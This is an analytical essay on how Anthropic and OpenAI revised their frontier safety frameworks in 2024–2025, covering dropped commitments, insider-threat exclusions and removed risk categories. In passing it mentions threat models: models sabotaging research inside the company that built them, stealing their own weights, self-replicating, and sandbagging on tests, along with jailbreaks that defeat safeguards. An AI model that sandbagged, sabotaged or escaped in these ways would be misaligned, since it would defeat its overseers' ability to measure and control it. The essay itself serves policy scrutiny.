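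Anthropic's reason was that models under ASL-2 "have not yet reached potentially harmful Capability Thresholds". This is again a judgment about the threat, and it is fairly sound, because if a model cannot help build a weapon, a copy of it usually cannot either. However, the same argument applies to stolen weights, and Anthropic kept the ASL-2 protections against opportunistic thieves. It may have thought weights more dangerous because a thief can keep training them, but it did not say so.

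ASL-2 was already in force, so Anthropic had a year of experience with it but cited no data from that experience, such as how often its monitoring caught an attack, how many false alarms the monitoring raised or how much staff time it took.

Anthropic added that distillation remained a concern for more capable models, which suggests that the protection should reappear at ASL-3. For ASL-3, version 1.0 had required limits on how many times each set of credentials could run the model, which would slow anyone collecting answers in bulk. The ASL-3 security standard in version 2.0 mentions neither distillation nor these limits. The practical effect may still have been small, since a company has a strong commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its product.

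### Lighter safeguards for trusted users

Anthropic said it had updated the ASL-3 deployment rules to allow "different levels of safeguards based on deployment context". Systems open to the general public would still have to pass intensive red-teaming, in which experts try to defeat the safeguards. For internal use, safety testing and use by sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic would instead rely on access controls and monitoring.

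In version 1.0, Anthropic already allowed access for a few vetted users with a beneficial purpose that could not be separated from the dangerous ability, such as biology that could be used for cancer research. Applying the same safeguards to everyone can hinder useful work, because a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses may also block people developing vaccines against them.

Version 2.0 dropped the condition that the benefit and the danger be inseparable. Under the new text, a trusted customer might get lighter safeguards just because the ordinary ones are inconvenient. Anthropic must set criteria for trusted access and show that the alternative controls give "equivalent levels of assurance", a demanding standard if the company applies it strictly. But the policy contains no measure of equivalence and no limit on the number of trusted users.

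Anthropic gave no evidence from experience for this change and claimed no new understanding of the threat. It could have kept the old condition and extended the exception to specific groups, such as safety testers, who need to see how the model behaves without its safeguards.

### What the revision added

The largest addition was a threshold for AI research. Anthropic added it because a model that speeds up AI development could shorten the time available for testing and safeguards. A model crosses the threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it dramatically accelerates progress, which Anthropic defined as two years of normal growth in effective compute within one year.

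Anthropic estimated normal growth at about 35-fold a year by multiplying the yearly gains from three sources: 4.2-fold from more computation, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and threefold from improvements after the main phase of training. Two years of such growth in a single year would be 35², or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

The threefold figure is an informal estimate, so this is less precise than it looks. If the true factor were two, normal growth would be about 24-fold and the trigger about 550-fold. Still, the estimate is public, so outsiders can challenge it.

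A model that crosses the threshold needs at least ASL-3 security. Anthropic expected to require stronger security to guard against theft by states, and a strong affirmative case about the risk of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It postponed the details until a model reached the autonomy checkpoint.

The revision also requires Anthropic to write two new kinds of report, a Capability Report on a model's abilities and a Safeguards Report that documents the protections and argues that they meet the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge both reports, and Anthropic must reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. It promised to publish summaries of both when it deployed a model.

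Internal teams would criticise the reports, and Anthropic would ask outside experts for input while it developed and carried out its assessments. Neither group could veto a decision. Anthropic would often use their comments only to improve later work, but it expected to seek them before making high-stakes decisions. It also promised to commission an outside review about once a year. This review would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

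With these additions, the revision did more than loosen the policy. For example, anyone who wants to challenge the safeguards can now examine at least a summary of Anthropic's argument for them. In version 1.0, Anthropic had promised to share test results, but not to make a written case that its safeguards worked.

### SaferAI's downgrade

SaferAI, one of whose members had criticised the vaguer testing rules, lowered its rating of Anthropic after the revision and objected to the move towards qualitative thresholds. It had set out its method in *Towards quantitative AI risk management* (2024), before it rated version 2.0. It scored companies from 0 to 5 on how well they identify risks, how well they analyse risks and decide which are acceptable, and how well they reduce them. A score above 4 meant strong risk management. Every company fell well short, and companies were weakest at defining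 an acceptable level of risk.

SaferAI wanted developers to first set a number for the risk they would accept, calculated from the probability and severity of harm, and then work out which safeguards keep the risk below that number at each level of ability. It illustrated the need for this with an argument between two people over whether ASL-3 safeguards are enough. One fears an attack that kills more than a million people, and the other puts the chance at about 5%, which makes the expected toll at least 50,000 deaths. The two may agree on every test result and still disagree about whether this is acceptable. SaferAI argued that a capability threshold without such figures hides the disagreement and leaves critics with no reasoning to challenge.

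SaferAI's objection that no AI company had set a numerical limit on risk applies to both versions, and its example concerned ASL-3 under the old policy. The 50% mark measured performance on a set of tasks, whereas SaferAI wanted a number for harm, such as IAPS's example of a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. Dropping the mark made Anthropic's policy harder to check but did not remove a limit on risk, because the old policy had none. Version 2.0 does omit one relevant figure from version 1.0, which defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

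The rating also left out internal governance. SaferAI considered governance important but worried about counting it twice, since good governance should already improve a company's other scores. The new reviews and reporting procedures could therefore help Anthropic's score only indirectly. SaferAI later made governance a separate dimension in a study of twelve companies' frameworks, which used 65 weighted criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic only 35%, though this was the highest score of any developer it assessed, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Because the method had changed, that score cannot show whether Anthropic recovered from the downgrade.

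SaferAI's preferred approach also had a practical problem. SaferAI acknowledged that little public research existed on how to convert a model's abilities into a probability of harm, and it had only just started a project to develop a method. It argued that the first risk estimates for nuclear reactors had also been poor, but that producing them led experts to publish their methods and improve them under outside scrutiny. This is a good argument for publishing rough estimates with their reasoning, but a weaker one for letting those estimates alone decide whether a model is safe to release.

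### The case for outcomes and the safeguards of May 2025

The best argument for outcome-based rules is that they focus effort on whether safeguards work. Under version 2.0, Anthropic must specify in advance what evidence would show that a released system remains within the accepted range of risk, and must review the system's performance regularly. If it chooses the evidence well, these reviews could reveal failures that a list of controls would miss.

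Established industries use a similar approach. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), international risk management standards emphasise whether the whole system is adequate and whether particular techniques are effective. They also require organisations to justify their risk criteria. AI developers' frameworks are agile, but often don't explain the reasons for their thresholds. On this view, a developer can give the reasons SaferAI demands and still leave the choice of controls open.

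The flexible standard had its first real test in May 2025, when Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards into force, and it did lead to real controls. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says these include Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content; access controls for trusted users who are exempt from this screening; red-teaming; rewards for people who report flaws; and intelligence about attackers.

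Anthropic has since made one of these controls a minimum standard by promising to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. SaferAI's member had expected experience to bring this kind of specificity. In principle, an outsider with access to both systems could check the promise by running the same attacks against each.

The evidence on security is thinner. Anthropic's list refers only to "a number of noteworthy security controls". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an Anthropic employee giving personal views counted resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) as a partial success for the policy and judged the policy's effect on information security to be mixed.

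The safeguards of May 2025 show that Anthropic could meet the flexible standard, but they do not show that the old list would have prevented those safeguards. Version 1.0 already called for classifiers, expert red-teaming, access for vetted users and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. To show that the added flexibility helped, Anthropic would need to identify a control on the old list that its engineers replaced with something better.

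## Anthropic, spring 2025: two changes made shortly before stricter safeguards took effect

Anthropic amended its policy twice in the two months before its ASL-3 safeguards took effect. In version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, it recorded for the first time that in October 2024 it had dropped a promise to prepare tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. In version 2.2, on 14 May, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to guard against employees who can get access to the systems that process model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. On its page of policy versions, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and version 2.2 as "a minor revision".

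### The promise to define the next level first

In version 1.0, Anthropic defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 because it expected any detailed account of later levels to be out of date soon. It promised instead to define the tests for each later level before training models at the level below, so that it would always have rules ready for its next model without writing them all at the start.

The order matters because a developer that designs a test after seeing the model's score can choose a limit to suit it. For example, a model that completes 60% of a set of laboratory-planning tasks would exceed a 50% limit set a year earlier. A developer setting the limit after seeing that score already knows that 50% would mean expensive new safeguards and 70% would not.

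Anthropic changed the promise in two steps:

| Version | What Anthropic promised to define | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Abilities and warning tests for ASL-4, then for each later level | Before further training of a model that triggers the current level's tests |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Thresholds for ASL-4, possibly not for every risk | Before deploying a model that passes an ASL-3 threshold |
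| 2.1, March 2025 | Any further thresholds for which the new safeguards would be too weak | While upgrading a model to the new safeguards |

The original promise therefore disappeared in version 2.0, while Anthropic was still working on the ASL-4 thresholds, and that version's changelog did not mention its removal.

Anthropic first recorded the change in a changelog five and a half months later, with version 2.1. It wrote there that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment, as if the decision were new. Anyone who relied on the web page of policy versions would still have missed the change, because the summary there covers only the new duty to review thresholds. That duty is broader than the one in version 2.0 in one respect, since it applies at every upgrade and not only to ASL-4.

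### Thresholds that do not form levels

Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise was that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so defining each level in advance would add needless complexity. The list of thresholds in version 2.1 supports this. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
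| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 security and deployment standards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 standards expected, details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and an affirmative case about models pursuing misaligned goals |
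| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably an affirmative case |

A model could reach AI R&D-4 without reaching CBRN-4, and the two require different security standards even though both are numbered 4. Anthropic therefore could not write one set of tests for "the level after ASL-3", because that level does not correspond to a single set of abilities.

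Version 2.1 added CBRN-4, which Anthropic defined as the ability to bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This extended the policy to a kind of attacker the older weapons threshold had not addressed.

Version 2.0 had a single AI research threshold, which a model could cross in either of two ways, and Anthropic expected to require security against theft by states for models that crossed it. Anthropic later split the threshold in two and set this requirement only for AI R&D-5, so a model that can replace an entry-level researcher needs only ASL-3 security. The split made the policy clearer, but it also settled an open question in favour of the lighter safeguard.

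The uneven grouping is a good reason to stop organising the promise by level, but a poor reason to stop preparing tests in advance, because Anthropic could have made the same promise separately for each kind of risk. For example, it could have promised to define its CBRN-4 tests before further training a model that had triggered the CBRN-3 tests. Version 2.1 keeps a similar deadline for safeguards, which Anthropic must describe before it trains or deploys a model that reaches the relevant threshold, but sets no such deadline for tests.

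Anthropic also did not report trying to keep the promise and failing. It may have noticed the problem with levels while drafting the new thresholds, which would be a kind of experience. But its published reason concerns how to classify abilities, and a reader could have made the same point in 2023.

### The dispute over ASL-4

The abandoned promise became news on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company was treating the model as ASL-3 although its policy did not define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The policy texts confirm that the promise was dropped in that revision.

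After publication, Anthropic said that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete included this response but replied that the original promise had also covered warning tests. Both statements are accurate. Version 2.2 describes the abilities that would require ASL-4, but it leaves most of the safeguards to a future update and lists no tests. Anthropic presumably had some tests by then, since it announced that it had ruled out a need for ASL-4. The policy does not show whether Anthropic designed them before or after training the model.

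A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether the release had technically broken the promise. Anthropic had called the ASL-3 safeguards precautionary and had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold. Under version 1.0, the promise would probably still have applied, because the duty began when a model triggered the ASL-3 warning tests, which Anthropic meant to trigger before a model became dangerous. By May 2025, however, the policy no longer included this duty.

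Obsolete also asked what a commitment is worth if a company can retreat from it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson replied that Anthropic could not simply change the policy at any time, because the board had to approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This requirement constrains management, but it does not help outsiders notice a change. Obsolete accepted that frameworks should change with new information and asked Anthropic to flag major amendments more clearly.

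### The employees excluded by version 2.2

Anthropic made the May change in a footnote. The ASL-3 security standard still listed employees among the attackers it covered. Before the change, the footnote committed Anthropic to controls against "most insider risk", with an exception for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic did not define this group, but the phrase suggests highly capable employees working for a foreign state, willingly or under pressure.

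In version 2.2, Anthropic promised controls only against "basic" insider risk and excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It distinguished basic from sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill. A basic insider has no access, even temporary, to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access, so even an inexperienced engineer who is allowed to ask for an hour on such a system counts as sophisticated.

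| Employee who tries to steal the weights | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A salesperson with no access to the relevant systems | Covered | Covered |
| An engineer who can request temporary access and wants to sell a copy | Probably covered | Excluded |
| An engineer with permanent access, bribed by a rival company | Probably covered | Excluded |
| An engineer recruited by a state that is targeting Anthropic | Excluded | Excluded |

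The last row did not change, because the standard already exempted state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, including through insiders. The edit's main effect was to exclude employees with access who act for themselves, for criminals or for competitors.

Anthropic did not say how many people this covers or define "systems that process model weights". The group may be tiny if the phrase means a few servers that store the finished model, but it could include much of the technical staff if the phrase covers every machine researchers use to run experiments with the weights.

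The line between insiders and outside attackers is also unclear. The standard still covers organised criminals and corporate spies, but they could get in by bribing an engineer or taking over an engineer's account. If Anthropic counts this as an insider attack, the exclusion also weakens protection against outsiders.

Anthropic had earlier planned controls for the people it now excluded. Its non-binding list of ASL-3 security measures, published in October 2024, included ending permanent, high-privilege access to the weights. Staff would instead get temporary access after justifying the request and getting a colleague's approval. Version 2.2 didn't cancel these plans, and Anthropic promised to keep strengthening its insider protections. But to meet the standard, it no longer had to show that these protections would stop an engineer with access.

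### Why Anthropic thought theft by employees mattered little

Anthropic defended the exclusion separately for each threshold that requires ASL-3 security. For weapons, it argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak, which works for almost any request, is more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they do not change the risk much.

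The argument fits the threshold, which is about beginners. If only a tiny share of people would try to build a weapon, and most of them would fail, an attack becomes likely only when many people have access to the model. But almost nobody gains access if an engineer steals the weights and keeps them.

But a thief can also publish the weights, and Anthropic cannot take them back, whereas it can patch a jailbreak. If, to use invented figures, a jailbreak gave 100,000 people an unguarded model for ten days, that would be a million person-days of use. A leaked copy that 10,000 people ran for a year would give 3.65 million. The jailbreak would then have to be almost four times as likely as the leak to be the greater danger. It may well be that much more likely, and the cost of hardware to run a large model would limit the spread of a leaked copy. Anthropic published no estimate of either.

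The small number of potential thieves is weaker support, because one theft is enough. If 100 employees each had a 0.1% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10%, compared with about 1% if there were ten such employees. The argument therefore depends on the number of employees who could steal the weights, which Anthropic did not give.

For AI research, Anthropic argued that the threats at AI R&D-4 generally come from a model sabotaging work inside the company that built it, not from stolen weights. Protecting the weights from theft does little to prevent such sabotage, because the company already uses the model internally.

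This argument is harder to reconcile with the rest of the policy. ASL-3 security is the only safety-level standard that Anthropic requires at AI R&D-4, and its purpose is to prevent theft. A thief would also gain a model able to do a junior researcher's work, and a less careful developer could run many copies of it. ASL-3 security also has to suffice until a model reaches AI R&D-5, which Anthropic defined as two years of normal progress in one. If a model produced only eighteen months of progress in a year, the policy would not require Anthropic to protect it from Anthropic's own engineers.

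Anthropic later took a stricter view of insiders for more capable models. In version 3.4 of its policy, it recommends that developers whose models can automate top-tier research teams guard against even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. The recommendation covers misuse of internal tools as well as theft. It is addressed to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to follow it.

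Anthropic presented the exclusion as a revised threat analysis. The changelog describes no control that had failed, cost too much or slowed research. Like the earlier exemption for state programmes, the edit changed which attackers the security had to stop, not how it had to stop them, so the complaint about prescriptive rules does not apply.

### Eight days before the release

The timing led critics to suspect that Anthropic had found its security short of the old standard and had lowered the standard to match. They reasoned that the company would have had little need to amend the footnote just before the release if its controls had already met the old standard.

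Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company began implementing the standard in anticipation of future models, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require it. According to the company, starting early let it develop and test the protections before it needed them. A team would find out which controls were hard to build during such preparation, so a lesson from implementation may have prompted the change, but Anthropic did not say so.

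The timing also has an innocent explanation. The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to analyse who might steal the weights and how. A company that finishes this analysis shortly before a launch may change its mind about insiders then, even if its controls are good enough. Anthropic also published its reasons and a redline of the changes, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide a retreat. And the old text already allowed interim measures to cover a shortfall.

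In its changelog, Anthropic explains why it excluded these employees, but not why it did so that week. The timing makes the critics' suspicion about its motive reasonable but doesn't prove it. The most useful evidence would be an assessment, made before 14 May, of whether Anthropic's insider controls met the standard in the old footnote. If they did, the critics are wrong about the motive. If they didn't, the next question is whether Anthropic revised its view of the threat before or after it learned of the failure.

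The date Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the weapons threshold for Claude Opus 4 also matters, because that conclusion obliged the company under its policy to apply ASL-3 security. If Anthropic reached that conclusion before 14 May, the old standard applied, and the company needed either the full controls or approved interim measures. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust should have received the plan for any interim measures. Anthropic could publish these dates, and the rough number of employees it had excluded, without giving a thief much help.

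## OpenAI, April 2025: dropped risk categories and testing duties

OpenAI replaced its December 2023 Preparedness Framework a month before Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders. OpenAI had announced the revision in February 2025 in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written ahead of an international AI summit in Paris. The company said it had gained insights from real-world testing, expert feedback and new research, and promised to incorporate what it had learned over the past year into the next version.

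Version 2 followed on 15 April. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "learned a great deal" from its own testing, outside experts and the wider field. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the kinds of work behind these lessons, such as threat modelling, developing tests and consulting experts, but not what the work found. Some of the lessons came from other companies. OpenAI's new reports on abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and Meta's framework informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track.

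OpenAI's 2023 rules required an internal summary of the evidence for and against a change. Neither the announcement nor the framework includes such a summary, and version 2 no longer requires one.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | OpenAI's reason | Experience cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked, with four written levels | Outside the framework | Does not fit the new criteria | None |
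| Risk levels | Low, medium, high and critical | High and critical | Lower levels not used in operations | Internal practice, without examples |
| Autonomy, nuclear and radiological risks | Tracked | Research only, except AI self-improvement | Immature threat models; classified information | None |
| Fine-tuned models | Test versions trained for each kind of misuse | Fine-tune if, for example, releasing the weights | Tests should match attackers' expected access | None |
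| Routine testing | Test continually, and whenever effective compute more than doubles | Automated tests before each covered release, with expert studies as needed | Models improve and reach users more often | Faster releases, without figures |

### Persuasion and the five criteria

OpenAI measures the abilities in its tracked categories at every release the framework covers, and prepares safeguards for them in advance. Under version 2, it tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria:

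1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: the same attacker could not cause the harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of, for example, 2021.
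5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can prevent it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criteria they fail. That depends on how persuasive a model is. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI rated a model medium risk if its content was as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece. A model rated high would match a "country-wide change agent", and one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

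A path from persuasion to mass death is easy to describe. A government could use a model to incite violence against a minority, or a campaign could talk people out of vaccination during an epidemic. The outcome is uncertain because it depends on many people's decisions, but the first criterion requires only a path that OpenAI can identify.

It is less clear whether persuasion risk can be measured. *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (Axios, 2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium on persuasion, so the company did have tests. But changing people's answers in an opinion survey doesn't show that a model could cause a riot. An anonymous AI safety researcher quoted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) also said that this risk was difficult to evaluate before release. Biology has a milder form of the same problem, because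 troubleshooting laboratory work in a test doesn't prove that a model could help someone complete a weapon.

The severity criterion excludes most persuasion at the medium level, because cheaply produced opinion pieces rarely lead to thousands of deaths. It also excludes election manipulation unless it causes deaths or economic losses on that scale, although effects on elections were OpenAI's main concern at the high level in 2023. A model at the critical level would easily meet the criterion, because its user could recruit people for almost any kind of violence.

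Although propaganda is old, persuasion seems to count as net new because the fourth criterion takes cost into account. If a personal conversation with a voter costs $20 with a canvasser and two cents with a model, the cost of reaching ten million voters falls from $200 million to $200,000, which a small group could afford.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that only the last criterion could explain the exclusion. Much of the harm from a medium-level model is reversible, because newspapers can correct a false story and OpenAI can ban the account that spread it. Mowshowitz objected that a more persuasive model could convince people to resist the correction, and he thought this problem would start well below the critical level.

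So persuasion fails the criteria at the medium level, but at the critical level it arguably meets all of them except perhaps measurability. The higher levels matter more because OpenAI designed the framework to prepare for future models. The company kept tracking biological and cyber abilities even though it judged that none of its models yet posed a severe risk in those areas.

Even if measurement was the obstacle, OpenAI could have moved persuasion to its new research categories, which cover abilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It did not explain why persuasion did not qualify for these either. Parts of the old category remain, since Version 2's research categories mention deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), both of which OpenAI had tested under persuasion.

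OpenAI said it would handle the rest by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. It also argued that many persuasion problems need a society-wide response. The prohibitions and investigations can stop a propaganda operation after it starts, but OpenAI cannot use them to learn before release whether a model has become much more persuasive.

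OpenAI had relevant experience, having published several reports since May 2024 on covert influence operations that used its models. If its investigators had usually caught such operations before they reached many people, that would have supported relying on monitoring. OpenAI linked to one of its reports on misuse but drew no conclusion from it.

OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal told Axios that the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks and was not "the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

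The rising scores make that suspicion reasonable but don't prove it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) note in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that OpenAI's o1 model had reached medium for biological and chemical risks as well as for persuasion. OpenAI still kept the biological and chemical category.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticised Anthropic's 2024 revision, thought OpenAI was right to drop persuasion as a risk category. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that he was somewhat worried about models manipulating and deceiving people, but less worried about models changing people's views, which was OpenAI's focus.

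### Persuasion after April 2025

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice later in 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. OpenAI returned to the subject in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California, the European Union and elsewhere. The document covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework.

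The harmful manipulation category returned without its old levels. OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for each of the other three risks, but none for this one. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, which is consistent with its April 2025 position. But OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and published them anyway, so uncertainty alone does not explain why harmful manipulation has no tiers.

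The *Frontier Governance Framework* also sets a far lower threshold for serious harm than version 2, including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A manipulation campaign could therefore count under the newer document but not under version 2. Because the newer document exists to satisfy the law, the return of the manipulation category does not show that OpenAI changed its mind.

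Before OpenAI made its decision, researchers at Cornell University and MIT had found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories, as Goldman and Kahn reported. This suggests that researchers can measure a model's persuasiveness, although trials with human participants would be slow to repeat before every release. But the finding concerns a beneficial change in beliefs, so it does not show that persuasive models could cause harm on the scale OpenAI's criteria require.

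A model clearly more persuasive than typical human writing and conversation would exceed OpenAI's old description of medium risk. It is less clear whether the model would count as high risk, because changing minds in individual conversations differs from changing a country's politics. OpenAI could reconsider the category when it rewrites its framework, a plan it announced in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

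### The end of the low and medium levels

OpenAI removed the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. But in February 2025, OpenAI said it could release a model only if the model was rated medium or lower with safeguards in place.

The two statements are compatible if OpenAI meant that the difference between low and medium didn't affect any decisions. Release depended on whether a model was rated below high. Mowshowitz accepted that the lower levels could seem useless, since everyone agreed that OpenAI could release medium models and any good model would by then be at least medium. But he had used the levels to compare models and was sorry to lose them.

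Version 1 gave the public an early warning, because a reader could see a model move from low to medium and know that one more step would block its release. Version 2 removed that warning, since a model barely above the old low level and one just short of high can both appear as "not high".

The bigger change Goldman and Kahn reported was that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. This is less of a departure than it sounds, because version 1 already allowed OpenAI to release a model with high-risk abilities if safeguards brought its rating down to medium. Mowshowitz called the new wording a large retreat but concluded that it was not a functional change, because both versions relied on safeguards to make such a model safe enough.

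Version 2 mainly changed how OpenAI checks the safeguards. Under version 1, OpenAI repeated its tests for dangerous abilities on the safeguarded model. A model that refused every question would appear safe, even if a simple jailbreak could extract the answers. Under version 2, OpenAI assesses each safeguard separately, for example by having experts try to defeat it.

OpenAI called the old method flawed, and Stein-Perlman agreed, for the reason just given. Replacing it is the most convincing improvement in the revision, although OpenAI did not describe a case in which the old method had misled it. Stein-Perlman still objected that OpenAI did not say how confident it must be that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

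### Autonomy and nuclear weapons become research topics

In version 1, OpenAI tracked autonomy as a single category. A model would be rated critical if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction, steal its own weights, or do AI research entirely on its own. Version 2 still tracks AI self-improvement but moves two other abilities to its research categories: a model's ability to copy itself and adapt, and its ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction.

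For research categories, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. It does not set high or critical thresholds for them or promise to measure them at every release. OpenAI said the threat models for these two abilities were not yet mature enough for tracking.

This is an argument that the old rule was premature, and it is better than the argument for dropping persuasion. OpenAI identifies the missing knowledge, commits to working on it, and says the abilities could qualify for tracking later. But it does not say what went wrong when it applied the old thresholds. Mowshowitz objected that needing more research does not remove a risk. He wanted OpenAI to keep tracking these abilities by judgement and to treat a model as high if it suspected the model was high. He also cited RepliBench, a new set of tests for autonomous replication,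 as evidence that the danger was close.

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons into research. It argued that important information is classified, that fissile material is hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. All of this was already true in 2023. OpenAI may have learned from running its own tests how much secrecy limited them, but it did not say so. Mowshowitz accepted the change because he thought biological weapons were by far the biggest of these threats.

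The research categories also include new subjects, such as sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. Stein-Perlman welcomed these additions and thought OpenAI's attention to misaligned models inside the company was much better than version 1's single sentence on alignment.

The uncertain status of long-range autonomy later mattered in a dispute. Version 2 requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches the high threshold for cybersecurity, but it describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Stein-Perlman noted in 2025 that it was unclear whether only models with both abilities needed the safeguards.

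Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards even though the model had triggered the cybersecurity threshold. If the duty applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy, OpenAI needs a way to decide whether a model has it, and Version 2 contains no threshold for that.

### Tests of fine-tuned models

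In version 1, OpenAI promised to test copies of its models that had no safeguards and were fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. To test for cyberattack risk, for example, staff would first train a copy to be better at hacking.

In version 2, OpenAI instead aims to approximate what expected attackers could get the model to do. It tests a copy of the model that rarely refuses, using the most capable settings and the best available scaffolding. Version 2 mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what testers should do if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

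Suppose a model solves 45% of a set of hacking tasks before fine-tuning and 65% after, and OpenAI's warning level is 60%. The old procedure would trigger a warning, but the new one might not if OpenAI planned to keep the weights private.

A reasonable argument for this is that customers who can only send questions to a model cannot retrain it. If OpenAI later lets them fine-tune it, that change may require new tests under version 2. But a thief who steals the weights can fine-tune them without permission.

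Testing fine-tuned versions of a model also helps estimate what better prompts and tools might later draw out of it. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Stein-Perlman objected that the company does not add a safety buffer to allow for this, and without tests of fine-tuned versions it has less evidence for how large the buffer should be.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI had dropped its duty to test fine-tuned versions of every model and had left this out of the changelog. None of the changelog's twelve entries mentions the change, though one promises "more detail" on elicitation. Goldman and Kahn reported that Adler wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was still happy overall that the company had updated the framework, which he noted it did not strictly have to do.

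Before the revision, Adler had praised the old promise as the strongest of any AI company's. But he wrote in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that public reports did not make clear whether OpenAI was keeping it. Someone who had worked on early tests for dangerous abilities commented that in 2022 everyone had assured him that fine-tuning would come eventually. Stein-Perlman wrote more bluntly that OpenAI had ignored this part of the promise.

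If Stein-Perlman is right, OpenAI had little or no experience of applying the rule it removed. It could clear this up by publishing which models it had fine-tuned for testing, how long the work took, and how much the scores rose. Consistently small gains would be a good reason to drop the rule, while large gains would be a reason to keep it and put more resources into the testing.

### Automated tests before each release

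OpenAI promised in 2023 to test as often as needed to catch any significant change in ability, before, during and after training. Version 2 omits the fixed trigger that went with this promise, a doubling of effective compute, and the changelog does not mention the removal. OpenAI must now test before any release that could plausibly reach a threshold not covered by an existing safeguards report. It also tests during development if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release.

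Version 2 describes two kinds of test. Scalable evaluations are automated and have warning scores that OpenAI sets in advance. Deep dives are slower and can include red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies and work by outside evaluators. If the model reaches none of the warning scores, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is below high and recommend no further action.

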